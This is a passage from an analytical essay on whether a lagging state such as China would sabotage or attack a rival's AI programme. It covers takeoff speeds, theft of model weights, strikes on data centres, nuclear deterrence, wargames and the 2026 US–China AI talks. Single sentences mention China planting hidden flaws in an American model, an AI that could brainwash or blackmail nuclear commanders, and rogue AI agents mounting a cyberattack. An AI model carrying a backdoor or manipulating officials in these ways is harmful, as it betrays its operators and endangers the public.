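These numbers depend on how capability is defined. If it means how much research a given stock of chips can do in a day, a 1,500-fold gap does not make the leader's army 1,500 times stronger. *Against racing to AGI* mentions work by Ding and Dafoe, who doubt that a country could quickly turn an advance in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends largely on how many drones and other weapons a country has, and factories take time to build them. But a state with better AI might need far less time to break into its rival's computers.

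The table also assumes that the follower stays eight months behind, which depends on when its own progress speeds up. If both sides accelerate on the same date, perhaps because both can use the same AI tools, the gap stays at 2 and the lag shrinks to 24 days without extra effort by the follower. If each side accelerates only when it reaches a certain level of capability, the follower gets there eight months after the leader, and by then the gap is about 1,500. Access to the leader's research tools may therefore matter more to the follower than how far behind it was at the start.

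During such an acceleration, the usual measure of the lag, calendar time, would be badly misleading. Six months in, the follower would be at a level the leader had passed eight months earlier, the same lag as at the start. Yet at its old pace, the follower would need more than five years to reach the leader's current level, even if the leader stopped advancing.

*Agreements Have a Clock* models a smoother takeoff that lasts 18 months. The paper measures capability from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, the leader takes about 15 months to get halfway and about three months to cover the rest. A follower that stayed six months behind would begin 0.06 behind on this scale and end 0.71 behind. Most of that gap would open in the last few months, when there would be the least time to react.

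### How long a lead has to be

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the speed of takeoff central to this debate. He argued that a project that reached strong superintelligence months before its nearest rival would have a decisive strategic advantage, and might be able to stop any rival from catching up. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on the book, explains that Bostrom divided takeoffs into slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones lasting months or years, and fast ones lasting minutes to days. What people now call a fast takeoff is closer to his moderate one. Bostrom thought the leading project might gain a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff, because growth would accelerate once AI supplied most of its own improvement.

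Two comments in the same group's next discussion, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), raised doubts about this. Grace observed that until AI supplies most of its own improvement, most of that improvement must come from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is also improving quickly. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that a very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else, but otherwise saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

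Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. In the industrial era, a great power with a 30-year lead could probably have conquered the world. The best navies of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of three years to about four months would match that 30-year lead, and technology companies often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

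Within months Kokotajlo found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). Kokotajlo had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. The two leads are like the distance and the time between two cars. If identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, they stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, while the distance between them grows. But if most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks sharply.

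Secrecy leaves less research that everyone can use. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public work, a general acceleration should speed up the follower too. If the leader generates most of its ideas inside one closed laboratory, with AI researchers that nobody else has, the follower benefits little. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. Christiano accepted that a major country, as opposed to a company, might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

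### Would growth outrun copying?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks a similar question about whole economies. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country twice as rich as its rival stays twice as rich. AI could change this, because a country could invest its output in more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and so on. Forethought illustrates the effect with the equation

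Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) its output after t years, and k a constant that sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. With k = 0.1, a country that starts at 1 doubles its output in five years, while a country that starts at 0.5 reaches only 0.67. The ratio between them has risen from 2 to 3. After nine years it is 11, although both countries obey the same equation.

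An early lead in AGI, quick adoption and reinvestment could reinforce each other until followers can no longer catch up, a result RAND calls a "decisive economic advantage". The leader would not have to threaten anyone or break any rule to gain it, so the lagging state could face ruin without an act of aggression to respond to.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half the world's output to outgrow everyone else. It thinks the United States might reach that share after developing AGI, and the United States and its allies combined already have that share.

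Forethought considers copying the strongest objection to the idea that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world. Laggards can buy new machines and take them apart, hire away engineers or train on a rival's models. American companies would also want to sell their AI's services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If an American AI showed German workers how to build better robots in a German factory, Germany would then have the robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could still outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

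This conclusion should not reassure China much. Forethought thinks the most likely version of that effort is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends the existing chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Washington might well forbid the sale of AI services to a Chinese factory, even though selling them to a German one would be ordinary trade. China does have an enormous manufacturing industry, so it would need fewer of the leader's machines than most countries would, and might mainly need the AI to run its factories.

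Copying may also be too slow. A reply on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that people leak and spy at a human pace, even when technology advances at 100 times its normal speed. Suppose a spy brings out one good set of secrets a year. If progress were ten times faster than today, the follower would miss the equivalent of ten years of progress at today's pace between deliveries, instead of one.

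AI might also speed up spying, by searching stolen files or finding weaknesses in a laboratory's network. But it would help the defenders too, and recruiting a human source would still take time. Kokotajlo expected the rate of successful spying to rise only a little, but was not very confident about this. Copying seems likely to keep a follower close if progress doubles in speed, but unlikely to if it speeds up tenfold inside closed laboratories.

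### If the follower steals the AI researcher

Stealing a model's weights at the right moment might help a lagging state far more than stealing ideas, because the state would not have to develop the model itself. Aschenbrenner warned that if China stole a model capable of automating AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and might even overtake the United States if it took less care over safety.

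After that, compute would matter most. Suppose the follower steals the model on the day the leader's research becomes ten times faster, but has only a fifth of the leader's chips. If research speed depends on the square root of compute, as in the earlier example, the follower's research becomes about 4.5 times faster. Six months later, the leader has made 60 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower 27, so the capability gap is about 21. Without the theft, a follower that started eight months behind and kept its old pace would face a gap of nearly 300.

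One theft would help the follower enormously, but it wouldn't let the follower keep up. To keep the gap below 2, the follower would have to steal the newest model about every six weeks. A government counting on a single successful theft should therefore be confident of joining the takeoff, but not of ending level with the leader.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In theory, progress could speed up sharply as AI contributes more to research. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. An AI contribution worth 1 percent of human research today would make little difference, but if it grew tenfold each year, it would equal human research in two years and be ten times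 as large in three. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI's growing contribution could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

Many researchers take seriously the possibility that progress will suddenly speed up. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that new ideas still have to go through procurement, production and adoption. These steps should slow the wider economy more than software research, where a laboratory can test an idea as soon as it has chips available.

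Evidence from the laboratories is mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If AI did a share s of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A share of 26 percent would make it about 1.35 times as fast, and a tenfold speed-up would require a share of 90 percent. The actual speed-up in August could have been smaller, since people still had to supervise, or larger, if Claude also did useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. The share's rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in half a year is more striking than its level.

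Google DeepMind reported the next month that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment. Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's senior leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

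The two companies measured different things, so both reports can be right. AI can take over much of the work without speeding up the results if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. Together, the reports are poor evidence that a takeoff had begun by the autumn of 2026, but they show how quickly AI is taking on the work that a takeoff would require.

Chinese developers also have capable coding agents, such as Kimi K3, so some of the current acceleration should reach both countries at about the same time. That would change if American laboratories developed a much better AI system for doing AI research and kept it to themselves.

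### Would a follower notice in time?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast it changes the economy. A rapid takeoff could happen almost entirely inside laboratories, before any new product reached the public. Outsiders would then see very little until the leader decided to use what it had. People who expect a gradual takeoff think economic change would follow AI progress more closely, in which case sales, jobs and factory output would give everyone plenty of warning.

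Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely and doubts that American security is good enough to stop it. For now, the companies also disclose a lot themselves. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions the month before. Chinese intelligence could track some American progress through such filings, but a secret government project would have no investors and so no reason to publish them.

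A lagging state might see evidence of the leader's progress and still not believe it. Delaney notes that more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters were wrong, China might be working on other approaches when the American breakthrough came. China might also track the technical progress accurately but fail to foresee its military consequences.

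The faster a takeoff is, the less likely a lagging state is to notice it before it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* models the discovery of a secret programme as a random event with a constant monthly rate m, so a rival's chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). At a rate of 0.1, the rival has a 70 percent chance of discovering a takeoff that lasts a year, but only a 26 percent chance of discovering one that lasts three months. It would then need more time to agree on a response and prepare it.

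Delaney suggests that a takeoff lasting months to years is the most likely to lead to sabotage. China might not notice a much faster takeoff until it was too late, and the United States might never get a decisive lead in a much slower one. In a very slow takeoff, the United States could also add computing power in small steps, leaving China no obvious moment to act.

This middle range runs roughly from the time a lagging state needs to notice and respond to the time it needs to catch up. A takeoff of that length gives it both a reason and an opportunity to attack. If noticing and responding take five months and catching up takes 12, takeoffs lasting between five and 12 months are dangerous. Secrecy raises both limits. If it increased the time to notice and respond to nine months, and the time to catch up to 29, as in the example with no diffusion, the dangerous range would run from nine months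 to 29, making it almost three times as wide. The lagging state would notice some faster takeoffs too late to respond, but would have reason to fear slower ones that it could previously have matched.

Catching up also gets harder as a takeoff speeds up, so the real limits would be less clear-cut. But the reasoning is consistent with the view of Rendall and colleagues, who think a state would be especially likely to risk war over a rival's AI if there were clear evidence that an intelligence explosion was under way. A medium-speed takeoff gives the lagging state time to collect that evidence and still act on it.

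A very fast takeoff avoids the risk of an attack only if the lagging state doesn't expect it. If Chinese leaders became convinced that American AI could go from ordinary to overwhelming in three weeks, they would have to decide whether to attack without waiting for proof, while American models still looked only a few months better than their own.

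## If catching up looked hopeless, would the lagging state use force?

A government that gives up hope of matching its rival's AI loses one of its reasons to hold off attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that Russia and other states with weak AI programmes might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing those rivals' best models.

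A state that loses hope of catching up also loses a more practical reason for restraint. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Karl Mueller observes that preventive attacks might look counterproductive to China if it were content to be a fast follower. The attacks would wreck the laboratories whose work it hoped to copy. If China could no longer copy that work, it would have less reason to spare the laboratories.

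But a government in that position would still have to prefer force to several alternatives, and believe that force would work.

### The alternatives

| Option | What it could achieve | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covert sabotage | Delays the leader without an open war | The delay may be short, and the leader may trace it |
| Open strikes on data centres | A longer delay | War with a nuclear power |
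| Pressure over Taiwan | Threatens the leader's supply of chips | Works slowly and could start the same war |
| A larger, better hidden nuclear force | Deters conquest whatever the leader's AI can do | Takes years and doesn't prevent economic decline |
| A negotiated limit on AI | Keeps the gap from growing | Hard to verify, and the leader gives up more |
| Alignment with the leader | A share of the benefits | Loss of independence |
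| Acceptance | Avoids the cost of every other option | Relies on the leader's restraint |

Britain chose something like alignment with the United States around 1900, when it stopped contesting American dominance in the western hemisphere. Many middle-sized countries would probably do the same if the United States had superintelligence. The Chinese Communist Party would find it much harder, because it would have to depend on a government it thinks wants to contain China.

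Acceptance might harm the lagging state less than it seems. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which the United States would almost certainly get its way, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so with almost no harm to itself. With only a decisive advantage, the United States might leave China alone, because a confrontation would disrupt trade, draw resources away from a booming economy and put American cities at risk if any Chinese warheads survived. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a shortage of military power.

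A state with no hope of catching up is badly placed to negotiate a limit on AI. It would gladly accept one, but the leader would be giving up a race it was winning. The lagging state's main leverage might be its ability to do damage, so sabotage and negotiation are not really separate choices. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to agree to limits.

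### How much delay would an attack buy?

The earlier worked example assumed that a successful attack removes the whole loss from being behind. A real attack would probably only postpone it, and a postponement is worth surprisingly little to a state that can't use the time. Being behind for ever costs that state 6. If an attack has an even chance of postponing the loss by n years, it is worth

0.5 × 6 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

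before subtracting its cost. A two-year delay is worth only 0.29, so a war that costs 2 makes no sense. The attack would have to set the leader back by more than 21 years. Even sabotage that costs 0.2 would not be worthwhile for a delay of six months, which is worth less than 0.08.

If a two-year delay would give the state enough time to draw level, the attack is worth 3 and the state goes to war instead. So the most dangerous government may be one that expects to lose unless somebody stops the leader, since one that expects to lose whatever happens has less to gain from an attack. A government without hope of catching up could still become dangerous if it had another use for the time, such as hiding its nuclear weapons better or pressing the leader to negotiate.

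The length of the delay depends on the target. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a cyberattack that ruined a training run might delay them by only a few days. Physical damage would delay them longer. If American computing power doubled every year, destroying 30 percent of it would set the total back by about six months, and destroying 75 percent would set it back by two years.

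Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja see an easier target in the supply chains for the best AI hardware, which they think a powerful state could block for months or years. Delaney expects a few nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere to set American AI back by years, and doubts that the United States could intercept every warhead. The explosions would also shut down much of the American power grid, so China could hardly expect a limited response.

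A false claim of sabotage might also do some damage. Delaney notes that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely say it had, and make the United States afraid to use the model in sensitive military work. This wouldn't stop the research, but it could delay the military dominance that China fears.

### Can the leader protect its data centres?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that attacks would stop a determined leader, because it could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere, spread the work across many sites or put the hardware underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and effort away from the race.

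Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right about the next few years. Delaney also expects that a determined China could sabotage American AI somewhat effectively without nuclear weapons. Mueller adds that protecting only some targets may achieve little, because an attacker will attack whichever laboratories, chip factories, power lines or people the leader left exposed.

They disagree more deeply about whether protecting AI projects would prevent a war. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry resilient enough to deter an attack, and Mazarr recommends dispersing, hiding and hardening it for the same reason. Hendrycks and Khoja would rather leave AI projects vulnerable to each other, because a secretive, heavily protected race could cause panic.

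Either side could be right, depending on which attacks the protection stops. Suppose a state can recover only by stopping the leader, and success is worth 6 to it. Whether or not the attack works, the state would lose 0.2 by attempting sabotage and 2 by launching a missile strike. If each has an even chance of working, sabotage is much the better choice. But if better computer security cuts sabotage's chance of success to 5 percent, the state would gain 0.1 on average from sabotage and 1 from the strike, so it would launch the missiles. If the leader also reinforced its buildings and cut the strike's chance of success to 30 percent, the strike would no longer be worthwhile. Protecting data centres from hackers but not from missiles could therefore be worse than protecting them from neither.

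Delaney suggests that people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. Mueller mentions the opposite idea, building them near civilians to make the threat of retaliation more credible. This would deter some attacks but make any that happened much more dangerous.

### Retaliation and the case against mutual sabotage

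The United States might use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on its AI. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left that option open even after a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be riskier still, because American commanders might not know whether the incoming warhead was nuclear.

Mueller thinks there must be some level of damage below which nuclear retaliation is not a real prospect, though neither side knows exactly where it is. Below that level, the obvious response is to damage the attacker's AI in return. This threat is weakest against a state that has lost hope of catching up, because its AI programme is worth less to it than the leader's is to the leader. Such a state might welcome an exchange in which both lose their programmes. If it expects to escape detection, no threat of punishment will have much effect.

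Rehman and colleagues doubt that mutual assured AI malfunction would stop a leader from racing, because a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. They also fear that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney add that nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, a launch, whereas AI improves in small steps and partly out of sight.

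Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong comparison, because their scheme relies on disabling a dangerous project before it succeeds. The saboteur therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike or be identified by its victim. They propose treating a large fleet of AIs doing fully autonomous AI research as the trigger for sabotage, and they expect this stage to last months or years, long enough for a rival to act. They also think vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without specifying how severe, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

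The reply is convincing about why sabotage might happen without a clear red line, but less convincing about why the leader would stop. A leader that expected sabotage might hide its project or hurry to finish. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that hiding and hardening the project would at least slow the leader down and reveal its intentions, but seeing those intentions could lead a desperate rival to go further.

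### Delaney's estimates

Delaney puts numbers on the chain from fear to American retreat:

| Claim | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |
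| All three | about 25% |

Delaney counts China as losing nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or China is no longer a great power. The second estimate covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, so it does not mean a 60 percent chance of war.

Multiplying the first two estimates gives a 42 percent chance of a damaging attack. There is a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, the outcome most likely to lead to a major war. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and small changes in them matter. If each estimate were ten points higher, the overall probability would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 percent. Delaney acknowledges that the estimates also affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

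The 60 percent estimate for an attack looks high. The attacks China is most likely to try, such as hacking, are the least likely to cause a six-month delay, and those most likely to cause one carry a serious risk of nuclear war.

Delaney doesn't say how much China's hope of fast-following lowers the 60 percent. Suppose Delaney saw an even chance that China had this hope, and put the chance of an attack at 45 percent with it and 75 percent without it. Proof that China could not catch up would then raise the overall chance of a damaging attack from 42 to about 53 percent, so most of the risk would exist even without such proof.

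### Would nuclear weapons still protect a state without superintelligence?

James Fearon's account of the commitment problem explains why a declining state might attack, but he doubts that AI would put a nuclear power in that position. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. China's nuclear weapons would likewise help protect it against invasion by a richer, cleverer United States.

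To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's weapons or an almost perfect defence. For a first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. The strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate its chances.

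Destroying an entire nuclear arsenal in one strike would be very difficult. Suppose China had 600 warheads and an American strike had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, six would survive, and the chance of destroying all 600 would be 0.2 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per warhead, there would be a 45 percent chance that at least one survived.

Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence would be no easier to achieve. The lagging state could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into the leader's cities by the routes that drug traffickers use. A general could also choose the direction of an attack by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could predict the result. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, states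 could keep missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow.

If Fearon is right, the lagging state has a second reason not to attack, which doesn't depend on catching up. In the worked example, if nuclear weapons cut its yearly loss to 0.2, it would not attack, however likely it thought it was to catch up in AI.

The calculation with 600 warheads treats each warhead as a separate problem, but an attack on the command system might disable many at once. Fearon suggests cutting that system off from outside networks and using printed code tables, and he expects any disruption to be temporary. He says he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, mainly because its owner could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else. Fearon's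 countermeasures take time to build. A new class of submarine takes many years, too long to help in a six-month takeoff.

Nuclear weapons also protect some interests better than others. Fearon thinks AI could help a state seize or defend less vital territory, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting might matter. Even if China felt safe from conquest, it could still fear losing its chance to take the island.

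Leaders' fears about AI may matter more than what it can actually do. Mueller warns that leaders could attack because they believed a disarming strike was coming, even if such a strike was impossible. Weisiger, who largely agrees with Fearon about the military limits of AI, expects preventive war to be unlikely unless leaders believe exaggerated claims about AI. Fearon's argument would therefore do most to keep the peace if Chinese generals accepted it, and they may find it easier to stay confident in their own weapons than in catching up, because they control the weapons.

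### What players do in exercises

Intelligence Rising is a game in which teams play governments and AI companies in situations that no real government has yet faced. Governments in the game that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The developers, who ran 43 games over four years, say this concern has grown over time.

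This is the most direct evidence that losing hope of catching up can lead to an attack, but the game's design makes that result more likely. Players know that transformative AI is possible, because the game is about it, so they don't share the doubts that may keep China calm today. They also put no real lives at risk. And we can't tell from "sometimes" how often teams that fell behind did something else.

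*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six RAND exercises using a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI's safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China, even if that meant giving up some of America's lead.

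Players' beliefs about the advantage therefore shaped what they were willing to do, as expected from the worked example. But everyone in Two Moonshots played an American, so the exercise can't show how Chinese leaders would respond to being behind. RAND's *Infinite Potential* series also includes Robot Insurgency, a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. One of the participants' main needs was to work out who was responsible. That could give some encouragement to a state planning covert sabotage, and an innocent state could be blamed for an attack.

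RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations. These exercises would be more informative about this question than any of the results above if some teams playing China were told that catching up is impossible and otherwise identical teams were told it will take a year.

### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China are already bargaining over AI, though not yet over how much of it to build. Progress was slow at first. The leaders' discussions in Beijing in May ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan 2026).

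At their September summit in Washington, the two governments went further, agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which kinds of incident would justify using the channel (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House announced that both sides would now call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI, so the dialogue's American name doesn't mean that Beijing has agreed to discuss superintelligence in particular.

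By November 12 the governments were developing the alert channel and planning to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. They also left their disputes over chips unresolved.

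The new American limits on renting chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, closing part of China's best route to catching up. Xi still met Trump and discussed AI. This is modest evidence that China would respond to a setback in catching up by bargaining before it used force. The evidence is only modest because Xi also wanted to protect a trade truce, and because one rule doesn't make catching up hopeless.

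None of the announced steps limits how fast either country develops AI, so they would do little for a government that had lost hope of catching up. An alert channel could still prevent a war that neither side wanted, for example by letting Washington ask about a data centre fire before blaming Beijing. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, favours starting with narrow risks that both countries share, because broad agreements may be unrealistic. A real limit would need inspections, and inspectors might learn military secrets. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that inspections would expose commercial secrets too, because military and civilian AI are often the same.

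### Where lost hope could tip the decision

The lagging state's leaders would deliberately start a major war only if they believed three unlikely things at once: that superintelligence was close, that their nuclear weapons would not protect them, and that an attack would win them enough time to change the outcome. Losing hope of catching up doesn't make any of these beliefs true, and it weakens the last one.

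A state would need much less reason to attempt covert sabotage than to start a war. It may try low-risk sabotage even when it expects to catch up, so losing hope would mainly affect how much risk it was prepared to take. In the worked example, if stopping the leader would let the lagging state recover, a government that was 90 percent confident of catching up anyway would accept a loss of up to 0.56 for an even chance of success. At 60 percent confidence, it would accept a loss of up to 1.4. That is still less than the loss of 2 from a war, but a government that had previously only hacked data centres might be willing to damage their power supply or attack their staff. The leader would be more likely to detect these attacks and retaliate, which could start a war that the saboteur had meant to avoid.

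An attack would add less to the lagging state's losses if a crisis were already under way. If the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan, China would already be suffering most of the losses of war, and also attacking American data centres might increase them by only 0.5. China would then have to be 92 percent sure of catching up, rather than 37 percent, to hold back. A Chinese government that was 85 percent sure would therefore attack the data centres during the war but not in peacetime.

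## Does the same expectation make the leading state more likely to strike?

The expectation that a lagging state will catch up gives that state a reason to wait, but it could also make the leader more likely to strike while it is still ahead. If the United States expects China to match an American breakthrough within a year, it expects to have only that year to use its advantage. Bas and Coe's model is consistent with this, since the state that gets a new weapon first may fight to keep its monopoly.

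### Why a state with AGI might attack

Burdette and Demelash built a framework for judging when the race to AGI could lead to preventive war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four variables, which are roughly:

- what kind of shift in power the state expects;
- how well each way of attacking would work;
- how much each would cost;
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger.

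Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if a state's leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. They conclude from three scenarios that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

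Their variables suggest some reasons for the difference. A lagging state would have to attack because of a forecast that its own leaders may dismiss as science fiction, whereas a state with AGI has already seen it work and could use it to plan the attack. James Fearon, who is otherwise sceptical about AI's military effects, accepts in Kreps and colleagues' RAND collection that if only one side could break into its enemy's military systems, its conventional operations could become much stronger, at least for a while. If both sides could do this, neither could be sure that its own weapons would work, which he thinks might mildly discourage both from attacking. So the leader's attack would be most likely to succeed before the follower caught up.

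The leader has much less of an advantage when it comes to the consequences of attacking. China would still have nuclear weapons, and an American president would have to be very confident in the AGI's plan to risk losing several cities.

The belief that being first brings a lasting advantage frightens a lagging state, which would be the permanent loser. But a leader that expects its monopoly to last without a war has no need to start one. The leader is more likely to attack if it believes that destroying the rival's programme would preserve its advantage, which would otherwise disappear.

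Clark adds that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly into the economy and the armed forces, because states may then feel they have time to catch up. Slow adoption should also make the leader less likely to strike, since a one-year monopoly on AGI is worth little if the army needs five years to make use of it.

In the RAND exercises with advisers to an American president, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage gave more aggressive advice. Predd and colleagues found that the advice also depended on how much time participants thought they had to respond. A follower that is about to catch up leaves the leader less time to respond. However, "more aggressive" can describe many policies short of war.

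### The leader's side of the worked example

The earlier worked example can be turned around to show the leader's choice. Suppose that the leader gains exactly what the lagging state loses, which is 0.3 a year for as long as it stays ahead. A permanent lead is then worth 6 and a two-year lead 0.585. An attack costs the leader 2 and has an even chance of making its lead permanent. If the follower would otherwise catch up after two years with probability p, and never if it fails, the leader's expected gain from attacking is

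0.5 × p × (6 − 0.585) = 2.71p

so it attacks when p is above about 0.74. The lagging state attacks when p is below about 0.37.

| Chance of catching up | Lagging state's gain from attacking | Leader's gain from attacking | Who attacks at a cost of 2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.29 | 2.71 | The leader |
| 80% | 0.83 | 2.17 | The leader |
| 60% | 1.38 | 1.62 | Neither |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.08 | Neither |
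| 20% | 2.46 | 0.54 | The lagging state |
| 0% | 3.00 | 0 | The lagging state |

The two gains always add up to 3. With these assumptions, a better chance of catching up shifts some of the motive for war from the lagging state to the leader without reducing the total. If an attack cost less than 1.5, at least one state would attack whatever the lagging state's chances of catching up were. If it cost more than 3, neither ever would.

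The example probably exaggerates the leader's motive to attack, because dominating a rival is usually worth less than avoiding domination. If being ahead were worth less than about 0.22 a year to the leader, it would not attack even a follower certain to catch up. Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about gaining a decisive strategic advantage. But the United States might accept more risk if it behaves as offensive realism predicts. According to this theory, great powers seek as much power as they can get, because they can never be sure of each other's intentions.

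The example also assumes that a successful attack ends the follower's programme for good, but in practice China would rebuild. If the follower were certain to catch up, the attack would have to delay it by more than 26 years to be worth a loss of 2, unless the leader could use a shorter delay to lock in its lead.

### The American debate over preventive war

The United States was in this position after 1945. It had the only atomic bombs for four years and a much larger arsenal than the Soviet Union for many years afterwards. Its officials expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb eventually.

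Some Americans wanted the United States to use its nuclear advantage while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack on the Soviet Union. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy.

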